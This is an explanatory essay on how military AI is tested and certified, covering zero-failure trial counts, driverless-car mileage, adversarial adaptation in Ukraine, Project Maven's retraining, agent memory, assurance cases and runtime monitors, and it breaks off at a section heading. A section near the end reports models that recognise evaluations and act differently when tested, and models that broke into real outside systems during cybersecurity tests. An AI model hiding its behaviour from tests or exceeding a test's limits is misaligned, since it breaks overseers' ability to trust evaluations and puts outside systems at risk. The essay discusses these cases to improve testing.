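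Most military AI does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers accept less protection against faults in exchange for more protection against the enemy. A classifier with a 1% error rate may be far better than a tired lookout, and testers can feasibly run the 299 error-free trials needed to demonstrate that error rate. Rare, grave errors are harder to test for. If officials want the seeker to mistake a hospital ship for a warship less than once in 100,000 encounters, testers need about 300,000 error-free trials on hospital ships, and few hospital ships exist to photograph.

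In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their own paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it absurd to claim that one limit on demonstrable reliability applies to all systems. People have often quoted the 1993 papers as if they set such a limit, for example one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The reliability testers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can gather about it and their budget. Littlewood and Strigini still thought that some systems needed to be more reliable than testers could show before the systems entered service.

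### What driverless cars have logged

The best-known application of the zero-failure formula is to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) treated each mile as a trial. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour.

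That is the easiest version of the claim to test, because it assumes a perfect record. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. To show that the cars were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Claims about more common events need far less driving. A developer could rule out a crash rate above the human rate by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before they put the cars on sale, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

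Ten years later, the fleets are much bigger. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. It runs more than 4,000 cars and had added 50 million miles in three months, according to the French technology site Clubic in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). At that rate it would have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles within days.

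Waymo's mileage alone does not show that its cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. The 275 million miles required must be free of deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Clubic reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The evidence is strong for the broader category it uses, crashes with serious injury or worse. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes, a 95% reduction, which implies about three where average human drivers would have had 58. These are the company's own figures, but the IIHS, American insurers' research institute, has studied 50 million of its earlier miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile. An average can hide a bad result in one place, though, and the institute also found that in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people did.

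The comparison covers the streets where the cars drive, and Waymo's figures leave out freeways. Analysts cautioned that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). According to Clubic, the cars also often drive empty between rides. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic has held up well, and so has their doubt about proving safety before release, since Waymo gathered much of its evidence after the cars entered service.

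No armed force has a source of trials like Waymo's. Waymo's cars drive every day in the conditions in which they are used, and the company must report its crashes to a federal regulator. A missile flies once and destroys itself, and often nobody can check what it hit. Navies fire few missiles in peacetime, and then at targets that their own side has set up. Weapons also have no equivalent of the three trillion miles that Americans drive each year, which provide a human benchmark for driverless cars.

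A long war does put systems to heavy use, but they change while the evidence builds up. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, point to Ukraine, where rapid software changes can affect battlefield results within months. By autumn, records from the spring may no longer describe either side's equipment. The exception is military AI that does the same job in peace as in war, such as a model that predicts engine wear. An air force could log real use of such a model on a large scale.

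### Making a small sample go further

Testers with few live trials can also use earlier evidence. In a Bayesian analysis, they start with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and update it with each result. The simplest prior counts earlier evidence as a number of failure-free trials. If analysts decide that tests of the previous seeker are worth 200 such trials, the new seeker needs only 99 more to reach 299.

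The reduction in trials is justified only if the 200 earlier trials are a good guide to the new seeker. An analyst who adopts that prior is 87% sure, before any trial of the new seeker, that it fails less than 1% of the time. If the prior is wrong and the seeker does fail 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing 99 trials, compared with 5% for the full test. Analysts can count each earlier trial as half a trial, which raises the live requirement to 199, but the discount is a judgement about how alike the two seekers are. Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software.

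The case for priors is still good. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, objected that Kalra and Paddock ignored everything about a car except how many miles it had driven without an accident, although nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence in advance. Its writer and colleagues had therefore worked out how much driving adds to that confidence. They found that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on the initial confidence.

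In defence, the earlier evidence is hard to obtain. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), a test journal article that works through a target detection example, proposes combining results from simulations and live tests of different realism, partly by Bayesian methods. It notes that companies hold training and test data to which the Pentagon may have no rights, while the Pentagon has sensitive mission data that it may be unable to share. Contractor, developmental and operational tests also have different aims, and different organisations run them.

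A sequential stopping rule also saves trials. Testers check the results after every trial and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the system, using limits set in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard version during the Second World War. Suppose the Navy wants to reject a classifier that fails 1% of the time and accept one that fails 0.1% of the time. Under one such rule, the testers accept after about 320 straight passes, and each failure adds about 254 to the passes required. They reject if the first failure comes within the first five trials or so, or the second within the first 260.

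A fixed plan with about the same risk of passing the bad classifier takes 473 trials and allows one failure. The sequential rule takes about 390 trials on average if the classifier is good and about 210 if it is bad, so most of the saving comes from rejecting bad systems early. The rule works only if the testers write the limits down first. If they plan 299 clean trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, the probability of passing a classifier with a true failure rate of 1% rises from 5% to 7.6%. The classifier must also stay the same throughout. If engineers repair it after a failure, the count starts again, because the repair can introduce a new fault that only another long clean run would rule out.

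Simulation can add far more trials than either method. It is most useful for systems that act rarely, as Butler and Finelli showed. If each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating their one-in-a-billion requirement would take 16 days for a system that acts once a month, but over a million years for a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. A seeker that identifies one ship per flight is close to the first case. Butler and Finelli also warned that tests of real systems often run slower than real time, because someone has to check whether each answer is correct. In a simulated scene, the testers already know the right answer because they put the ship there.

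By 2011, computers had become so fast and cheap that Littlewood and Strigini thought very long simulated tests were feasible. They wrote that the doubt then shifts from the number of trials to whether the test equipment and the method for marking each answer right or wrong can be trusted. For a seeker, testers have to ask whether a neural network responds to the simulated sea as it would to the real one.

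The seeker's real failure rate is at most its simulated failure rate plus the probability that it passes in the simulator and fails in reality. A million simulated trials can show that the first part is tiny. To show that the second part is below 1%, at 95% confidence, the testers need 299 live trials that they have also reproduced in the simulator, with no case in which the seeker passed the simulated trial and failed the real one. They therefore still need 299 live trials, though they can use them to check the simulator instead of measuring the seeker's failure rate directly.

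Testers can improve on this by comparing the classifier's numerical scores in the two settings, which gives more information per trial than a pass or a failure. They can also check a simulator once and use it for many versions of the seeker. But a simulator that is good enough for one network may not be good enough for the next, if the next relies on some detail of wave texture that the programmers left out. The Department of Defense knows of no way to validate a simulator without live data.

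Civil industry has the most experience with simulated testing, but it developed its methods for conditions in which nobody is jamming the sensors. Sofia and colleagues argue that the armed forces can use this work but must first find out what it lacks under attack. They schedule an open robustness benchmark for 2027 to 2029 and validation in realistic operations for 2029 to 2030.

### When the enemy chooses the trials

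Even with prior evidence, stopping rules and simulation, a reliability claim depends on the assumption that testers draw their trials from the conditions in which the seeker will work. An enemy has every reason to make that assumption false. Suppose the classifier is always right in 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of light, haze, sea state, range and angle, and always wrong in the other one. If all the combinations are equally common, it fails about 0.1% of the time and has a 75% chance of passing 299 random trials without an error. An enemy who knows about the failing combination and can bring it about could make the classifier fail nearly every time.

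The testers estimate the sum of w × f over all the combinations, where f is the failure rate in a combination and w is the share of encounters that fall in it. They take the values of w from their own sample, but in a war the enemy can influence them. An enemy with complete control could push the overall failure rate up to the largest f. No enemy has that much control, but a captain can wait for fog, repaint the ship, rig a false funnel or sail close to a tanker. The rate in war will lie between the average and the worst case, depending on what the enemy can change and what the enemy knows. To put an upper limit on the worst-case failure rate, the testers need all 306,176 trials, and these cover only the conditions that they thought of.

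The weak combination may not be hard to find. If some ships keep surviving attacks, their navy will look for what they have in common, and a captured seeker would let its engineers search for weaknesses in a laboratory. Any weakness they find will work against every copy of a frozen model. Firing several missiles, the usual remedy, is then much less effective, because a paint scheme that fools one missile will probably fool them all. By contrast, four missiles that each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as faulty motors, will all fail in about one salvo in 10,000.

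Testers can also include attacks in the test, and the 2024 article on target detection lists evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters the input to escape detection, among the ways to assess robustness. Such tests are worth running, but the zero-failure formula does not apply to their results. A red team chooses each attempt after studying the earlier ones, so the attempts are not independent and do not come from a fixed population. Even if 299 attempts all fail to fool the seeker, the testers cannot conclude that its failure rate against an enemy is below 1%. They can report how many people worked on the attacks, for how long, and whether they had a copy of the model. The Navy then has to judge whether the enemy will have more people, more time or better access to the model.

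## Why test results for a learning system go out of date

Suppose the Navy has run its 299 trials without an error and now trusts the image classifier in the anti-ship missile's seeker. It still has to decide how long to rely on that result. Testers use the term evidence currency for whether a past result still applies to the current system. A result for an AI-enabled system can go out of date because the developers retrain the model, its inputs change, an enemy adapts, a supplier replaces the model, or the system accumulates stored memory.

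Retraining a system or adopting a supplier's new model changes the software, so a careful programme office will have a record of it. Performance can also change while the version number stays the same, because the system meets new terrain or a cleverer enemy, or has stored more in its memory. Engineers call this drift. It is harder to manage than a software update because nobody has to announce it.

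### Retraining on purpose

The Pentagon's Project Maven is an early example. In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, then a deputy chief of the project, said that staff at Africa Command had retrained their first algorithm six times in five days. If the algorithm labelled a palm tree as a person, for example, an analyst could press a "train AI" button to save the video frames on either side of the mistake. Labellers outside the theatre then corrected the labels, and the developer retrained the model and sent it back, all within about a day.

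A test of Monday's version was therefore only indirect evidence about Friday's. Retraining adjusts parameters that the whole network shares, so a correction for palm trees can also change how the model handles trucks. To show an error rate below 1% for each of the six versions, at 95% confidence and without counting earlier results, testers would have needed 1,794 error-free trials in total that week.

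Retraining also depends on the quality of the new labels. Floyd said some of the project's best labellers were airmen waiting for security clearances. But Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, told The Wire China that volunteers from the services were inconsistent and sometimes got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images.

Operators could also change the results without retraining. Floyd described a "slide rule" for confidence. One operator might set it to show only detections with at least 80% confidence, while another might lower it to 20% to catch objects that people would miss. The lower setting finds more real objects but usually raises more false alarms, so a false-alarm rate measured at 80% does not apply at 20%.

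### New terrain, seasons and sensors

Maven's developers trained its early algorithms largely on drone video from the Middle East. When the US military used them in the Philippines, Manson said, the background was mostly green, the objects were different, and accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks or to tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so analysts could not use them to assess battle damage.

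The team gathered new satellite images, including some of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the models. Detection scores that had fallen to between 10% and 30% began to recover. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson described staff calling Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business for better algorithms and retraining them overnight. She told The Wire China that the recovery still took time, which matters most in the opening days of a war. Her percentages are best read as rough, since the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy at all, partly because it had no figures for how well people did the same job.

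A model's accuracy can fall like this even if it performs as well as before in each kind of scene. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time over desert and 30% of the time over forest. In a test set that is 95% desert and 5% forest, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 30%, or 87%. If the unit moves to an area where 95% of scenes are forest and 5% are desert, accuracy drops to 33%. If testers had reported the desert and forest figures separately, both would still be valid after the move, but there would be no figure for snow unless someone had tested it.

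New sensors have a similar effect. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) describes thermal cameras replacing optical ones on a significant share of Ukraine's small drones. Thermal cameras record heat, so a hot engine may be the brightest part of an image in which paint barely shows. A buyer can therefore learn little from a test on optical images about a classifier that now receives thermal ones. Images from the same sensor can also vary. The US military has collected images of Chinese ships in bulk since 2023 and has shown that an algorithm can recognise a Chinese destroyer, but Manson reported that a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera.

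Testers can try to detect unfamiliar inputs. At a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023), Jane Pinelis, then at the Pentagon's digital and AI office, described a test that calculates how far a data point lies from everything in the model's training data. A large distance is a warning that earlier accuracy figures may not apply, but testers can learn the new accuracy only from new labelled examples. Asked how her group would handle new environments, Pinelis said it would train on the data it had, but she put much of the emphasis on learning after fielding.

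Public figures for Maven are old as well. According to War on the Rocks, the most recent are from 2024, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures predate the 2026 US campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven may have performed better or worse over Iran than it did in 2024, and the older figures are not enough to tell which.

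### An enemy who adapts

An enemy, unlike terrain, looks for the changes that will most weaken a weapon. The best-dated evidence comes from GPS-guided weapons in Ukraine. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming*, citing the Washington Post, reports that in a confidential Ukrainian evaluation, Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, hit its targets more than half the time in early 2023 but less than 10% of the time some months later. The evaluation attributed the drop to Russian GPS jamming. According to two artillery commanders cited by The Japan Times (2024), Ukraine stopped using the shells.

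A gunner who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit needs four shells at a 50% hit rate, but 22 at a 10% hit rate. If the rate fell from 50% to 10% and the gunner kept firing four shells based on the earlier figure, the chance of hitting anything would be only 34%.

Bombs fitted with JDAM, an American GPS guidance kit, lost accuracy even faster. Ukraine first used them in February 2023, and their hit rate dropped within weeks, once the Russians discovered that the kits did not resist jamming. Some bombs then missed by 20 metres and others by more than a kilometre, according to the Kyiv Post. Jamming also affected rockets from the HIMARS launcher, and officials in Kyiv were urgently asking the Pentagon for upgrades, according to the Washington Post article carried by the Sun Journal.

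None of these weapons depends on machine learning. The shells that missed at the end of 2023 could have been identical to those that hit at the start. The figures show how quickly an enemy can make test results for a fixed design out of date, but they do not give the rate for a neural network.

Drones have been through the same contest. A Ukrainian officer named Shutyi recalled in Euromaidan Press that his unit met almost no electronic warfare near Donetsk in late 2022, and that one commercial quadcopter survived there for six months. This changed in January 2023, after the unit moved to Huliaipole, in the Zaporizhzhia region. Because the unit had moved, his account doesn't show how much of the change was due to Russian adaptation. The war correspondent David Kirichenko told CEPA that each cycle of adaptation and countermeasure typically takes a few months, but sometimes a few weeks. The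 Australian Army Research Centre, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian practitioners and industry from 2024 to 2026, found that the cycles had sped up.

Russia and Ukraine keep changing the conditions that each other's equipment faces. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025), by August 2025 some radio-controlled drones could change frequency in flight, or acquire a target automatically after losing the link to their pilot. Russia has since fitted some of its long-range Shahed-type drones with rear-facing jammers to disrupt interceptor drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, Oleksii Vyskub, would not call this a "super innovation". Even so, an interceptor that passed its tests against older Shaheds may now face one that jams it.

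Automatic target acquisition makes a drone less dependent on a radio link, but it also gives the enemy a reason to try to fool the recognition software with decoys, netting or paint. The enemy is likely to adapt to a learned model introduced to counter jamming, just as it adapted to radio links.

### A supplier who replaces the model

An army that builds a planning tool on a commercial language model depends on the supplier's releases. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, within 30 days of release, and that these models are updated every few months. On 1 May 2026 the department raised the number of frontier suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Sofia and colleagues use the term "lifecycle paradox" for the wider problem that forces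 buy platforms over decades, while the AI models on them may need updating within hours.

Such a replacement can be a bigger change than one of Maven's retrainings. The new model may differ in size and training data, and instructions that staff adjusted for the old one may work less well. War on the Rocks reports that frontier models made up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions on the HalluLens benchmark. Such figures go out of date quickly, but the range is so wide that a result for one model is weak evidence about its replacement. This argument rests on how often new models are released and the rules for adopting them, since the cases on record do not include measurements of a military system before and after a swap.

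A supplier can also stop maintaining a model. Kraus (2026) recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Project Maven kept using Google's algorithms after Google's contract ended in 2019, with another company maintaining them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. An algorithm without a maintainer can keep running, but nobody will retrain it when the terrain changes.

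### An agent's memory

Language-model agents add another reason for test results to go out of date. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, August 2026) examines it. Command and control means directing forces by building a picture of the situation, deciding and issuing orders. Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

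In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships. It combines radar, aircraft reports and sonar, decides which sensors to query next, and keeps its notes when the watch changes. The relieving officer inherits the picture along with the agent's inferences from earlier observations, and the system does not mark which parts are inferences.

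Suppose the agent notes on Monday that a trawler is harmless because it has held its course. On Tuesday the note leads the agent to query radar about the trawler less often, and by Thursday an officer may mistake the note for a sailor's own observation. The agent now gathers information differently than it did in testing, though nobody has changed the model or the software. Under existing practice, testers repeat tests after declared changes. Nobody has declared one here, so nothing prompts a retest, and the configuration records still describe the system that the testers approved.

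Some experimental evidence supports this. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which researchers altered an agent's stored memory while keeping its environment and tools the same, and compared it with a copy that had no memory. Changing the memory changed the agent's behaviour. Other work they cite found that an agent can hold an outdated note and its correction at once, with no way to tell which is valid.

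### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Richard and colleagues screened 26 documents on testing AI-enabled or autonomous systems, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct test practices. They sorted the practices by eight qualities being tested, such as robustness and security, and by three stages of a system's life. They also held a dozen interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with people from operational testing, defence acquisition, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

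For each practice, they worked out what it takes for granted about the system, and kept an assumption only if a description of the method stated it or directly implied it. They then compared the results with seven properties of agents, including persistent memory, an expanding set of tools and delegation to other agents. They concluded that these properties weaken all eight assumptions:

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | What weakens it in an agent |
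|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | Testers can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent puts together new actions from its tools |
| Specifiable inputs | Testers know in advance what the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources as it runs |
| Fixed integration surface | The list of connected tools and platforms is final before fielding | New tools and subagents join later |
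| Repeatability | Repeated trials are independent draws from one stable process | Each step feeds the next, so early differences spread |
| Evidence currency | A result holds until someone declares a change | Memory alters behaviour with no declared change |
| Objective stability | The goal stays the same from test design to execution | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | A part that passed alone is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the whole | Agents pass each other text that they write as they run |
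| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | Opacity, speed and delegation reduce both |

Another of the paper's cases, an agent that reassigns units, shows the problem with bounded behaviour most clearly. One proposal moves a maintenance unit between support areas. Another takes away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both as "unit reassignment" and samples one might test only the harmless move.

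Repeatability matters because calculations based on zero-failure trials depend on it. In one of the paper's cases, two staffs give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans, though neither staff has made a mistake. If each step of a 20-step plan has a 95% chance of coming out the usual way, multiplying the probabilities, as Dijkstra did for the parts of a program, shows that the whole plan will do so only 36% of the time. This variation is tolerable if testers run the agent many times and measure it.

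Dependence between trials weakens the evidence more. If an agent keeps notes from one trial to the next, n trials whose outcomes have pairwise correlation ρ give roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Testers can restore independence by wiping the agent's memory before each trial, but then they are testing an agent without the notes it will accumulate in service.

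Testers may be unable to tell from outside when objective stability fails. One agent in the paper coordinates several levels of command and reorders priorities as a campaign develops. It may do so in response to new intelligence, as its users want, or because it has misread the commander's intent. The new list of priorities can look the same in either case. Richard and colleagues found candidate measures of such goal drift but no established criterion that testers could apply.

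The evidence on composability is more concrete. In one experiment, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests, but the attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining the models. The attacker chose the combination to get unsafe results, so the figure doesn't predict how a staff's agents would behave together.

Richard and colleagues argue that the inference from a test result to a claim about the system in service breaks down. The agent may have passed the test, and the claim may be sensible, but the pass no longer supports the claim. They think testers can still support narrower claims, for example about a limited role.

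The paper acknowledges that it relies on the public record, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and official documents leave out much of what skilled testers do informally. It also infers the strain on test methods from the properties of agents, without demonstrating it in operational tests. Its interviewees were chosen through personal relationships. The finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions is less striking than it sounds, because the paper set out to identify the assumptions that agents affect. The list gives testers useful things to check, but it doesn't measure how often, or how badly, a fielded agent departs from its test results.

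### Models that recognise a test

All these causes act after the test, but some language models may also give misleading results during it. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety tests, and cards from 2026 report signs that models can recognise an evaluation. For example, a model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. If the model then behaves differently, the results show only how it behaves when it is being tested.

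Suppose a resupply agent recognises 95% of tests. It breaks a rule in 0.1% of the tasks it treats as tests and in 5% of those it treats as real. The testers will measure a violation rate of 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%. In service, if the agent treats every task as real, the rate will be 5%, about 14 times higher. Running more trials would only make the 0.35% estimate more precise.

Military tests may be unusually easy to recognise. Exercises use invented countries and known ranges, and their messages often carry the word "exercise". Testers can remove some of these clues, but without that label, people could mistake the messages for real orders.

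A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. Richard and colleagues mention failures in evaluation programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. In Anthropic's incidents, its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

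### Whether freezing the model solves the problem

One option is to freeze the system, like the model in the missile's seeker. Maven was retrained six times in five days, which does not fit the similar distinction in War on the Rocks between narrow AI systems that "stay fixed" and generative models that change constantly.

Freezing a model prevents deliberate retraining from making its test results out of date. It can also stop a supplier from replacing the model, provided that the armed forces hold a copy and have the right to keep running it. If they use the model through the supplier's service, the supplier can withdraw the tested version. A frozen model also lacks the improvements in later releases, including security fixes.

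Freezing or wiping an agent's memory makes the agent less useful. The resupply agent, for example, would forget earlier deliveries. Richard and colleagues make the same point about the maritime agent. Engineers can instead lock only the parts that take action and let the agent keep updating its notes, although the notes may still influence what the locked parts do.

Freezing a model does not stop its inputs from changing or the enemy from adapting. Drift in a frozen model comes only from changes in the images, although Manson describes it as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use. Excalibur's loss of accuracy did not require any change to the shell, and the enemy has more time to study a model that stays fixed. Freezing would not stop a language model from recognising a test either, because the frozen copy would keep that ability.

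Freezing a model makes a decline in its performance easier to diagnose. If a frozen classifier with no memory starts to fail and its hardware is sound, the cause must be a change in its inputs. When developers retrain the model every day, testers have to separate the effect of changed inputs, such as new terrain, from the effect of the latest version.

If Maven's algorithm had been frozen, its accuracy in the Philippines would have stayed at 30% or below. Its users could have either kept an algorithm whose test results no longer applied or switched to a retrained one that nobody had yet tested to the same standard.

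## Certifying narrower claims with operating limits and runtime monitors

Maven's users in the Philippines could also have switched the algorithm off there and kept it only for the Middle East, where its test results still applied. Testers cannot finish testing a claim that a system works in every place and against every enemy, but they can often finish testing a narrower claim, provided that something keeps the system within its limits.

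Engineers set out such claims in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable, made up of claims, evidence and the reasoning that links them. Richard and colleagues found the reasoning to be the weakest part for agents. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises test teams to divide a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough for concrete evidence. It also advises them to record "defeaters", the facts that would undermine a claim.

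### Four claims in place of one

Suppose an army wants to buy a drone that hunts tanks with a frozen image classifier, and its maker claims that the drone engages only valid targets. No set of tests could establish this. "Only" allows no errors at all, and the claim names no place, season or enemy. "Valid" also includes legal judgements, such as whether a tank's crew is surrendering. Analysts could replace the claim with four narrower ones:

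| Narrower claim | Evidence | Reasoning | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| In daylight, over a named desert region, this version of the classifier labels fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as tanks | Trials on 299 independent civilian vehicles from that region, with no error | If the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run would happen at most one time in 20 | A new camera, new terrain, or an enemy who alters vehicles to cause errors |
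| The drone cannot release a weapon outside an area that the commander has drawn | A proof that the release program compares position with the area correctly, and flights along the edge | The program is short, contains no learned model and ignores the classifier's output | A false position from fake GPS signals |
| The drone cannot release a weapon until an operator approves that target | Inspection of the release circuit, and trials that show operators some wrong targets | The circuit stays open without an approval message | Operators who approve almost everything |
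| If the drone loses its camera, position or radio link, it holds fire and flies home | Flights in which testers cut off each of these | Engineers can list these failures and cause each one on purpose | Several failures at once, or no safe route home |

These claims need different kinds of evidence, and only the one about the classifier depends on a large sample. They can also become invalid at different times. If the maker retrains the classifier, for example, the army needs new evidence for the first claim, but the proof about the release program still holds.

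Together, the four claims are still weaker than the original. The classifier could misclassify a civilian truck inside the area at noon, and a hurried operator could approve the attack. If the classifier mislabels 1% of civilian vehicles and operators approve 10% of its mistakes, the drone will attack one in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it examines. Testers have to measure the 10% on the classifier's own mistakes, because a truck that the classifier mislabels as a tank may also look like one to the operator, and testing with ordinary pictures of trucks will give a figure that is too low.

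Combining the claims into one level of confidence is also difficult. If analysts put the chance that each claim is wrong at 5%, the chance that at least one of the four is wrong could be as high as 20%. The Department of Defense lists this difficulty among the drawbacks of assurance cases, along with the time they take and how complex they can become.

### Writing an operating envelope

The claim about the classifier holds only under stated conditions, which make up the drone's operating envelope. For this drone the envelope might read:

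- Place: inside the area drawn by the commander, in the desert region where testers collected the images.
- Light and weather: the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon, and visibility of at least 5 kilometres.
- Height: between 300 and 3,000 metres.
- Equipment: the tested version of the classifier, with the tested camera.
- Targets: three listed types of tank.
- Opponents: no known use of decoys or camouflage that the tests left out.

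A narrower operating envelope greatly reduces the testing. The anti-ship missile's seeker needed 306,176 error-free trials to show a failure rate below 1% in each of 1,024 combinations of conditions. If the Navy approves the missile for only two of the four levels of each condition, testers need 9,568 error-free trials to cover the remaining 32 combinations. The Navy would not be allowed to fire the missile in the other 992, but the 32 could cover a large share of real encounters if it picks the most common levels.

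A person or a monitor also has to notice when the drone goes outside its operating limits. The drone can read its height and position from its instruments, work out the sun's angle from the time and place, and estimate visibility from the contrast in its images. To detect unfamiliar scenes, engineers can measure how far an image lies from the training data, as in the Pentagon test that Pinelis described. No instrument on the drone can check the line about opponents. An intelligence officer who hears of new decoys has to tell the unit, and the unit needs the authority to stop using the drone.

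The envelope should also specify what the system does when it reaches a limit. The drone might stop looking for targets but keep flying, hand the decision to its operator, or return to base. A missile in flight has fewer options, and the best may be to ditch in the sea.

Makers of driverless cars already work this way. They declare the weather, road types and speeds that a car can handle, then draw test scenarios from that range. Richard and colleagues explain that testers can then report coverage as a share of that range. But they doubt that the method transfers easily to command and control, because engineers can specify driving conditions fairly well in advance, but a contested battlefield much less well. An enemy who learns that the drone stops working at dusk will move tanks after dusk. The claim about the classifier would still be true, but the drone would be much less useful.

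The Department of Defense suggests widening such limits gradually through task-based certification. An autonomous system would earn approval for one task at a time, as a human operator does in training, and officials would withhold approval for tasks in which it had not proved trustworthy. The drone might first qualify to report tanks, then to track them, and only later to attack them. The department acknowledges that scoring tasks with complex decisions is partly subjective.

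### A simple program that watches a complex one

Engineers can enforce some limits automatically. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, separately verified monitor watches a complex controller.

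The controller in that cockpit was a person, but it could equally be a neural network. The system repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be if it obeys, and whether the fallback could still recover from there.
3. If it could, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the switch gives control to the fallback.
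4. The fallback flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance. In an F-16 it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.
5. The complex controller gets control back once the aircraft meets a set condition, such as a clear path.

The main published standard for this arrangement is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to Seto and colleagues, who called it the Simplex architecture in 1998, and to Sha, who in 2001 described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". Airliners already use a version of it. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747, and the second keeps the aircraft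 within the 747's simpler limits.

Runtime monitors appeal to testers because the safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to re-verify the monitor when the controller changes, and that a more complex controller does not make the monitor harder to verify. ASTM revised its standard so that makers could upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Makers can also use functions whose source code they do not have.

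Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the monitor, switch and fallback must still meet the same level of assurance as the complex function would have needed, although engineers apply that effort to a much smaller program. Engineers must also check the sensor data before the monitor uses them, since a monitor given the wrong altitude will enforce its limit at the wrong height. They also need some confidence in the complex controller, as Hobbs and colleagues note, because a controller that triggered the fallback every minute would be safe but useless.

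*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. The fallback, which may itself be a neural network, proposes a recovery path at each step, and the system accepts a new command only if that path passes the check. If the check fails, the system can follow the last path that passed. The case studies include groups of F-16s whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands but did not cause collisions.

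### How high the drone must be when it switches

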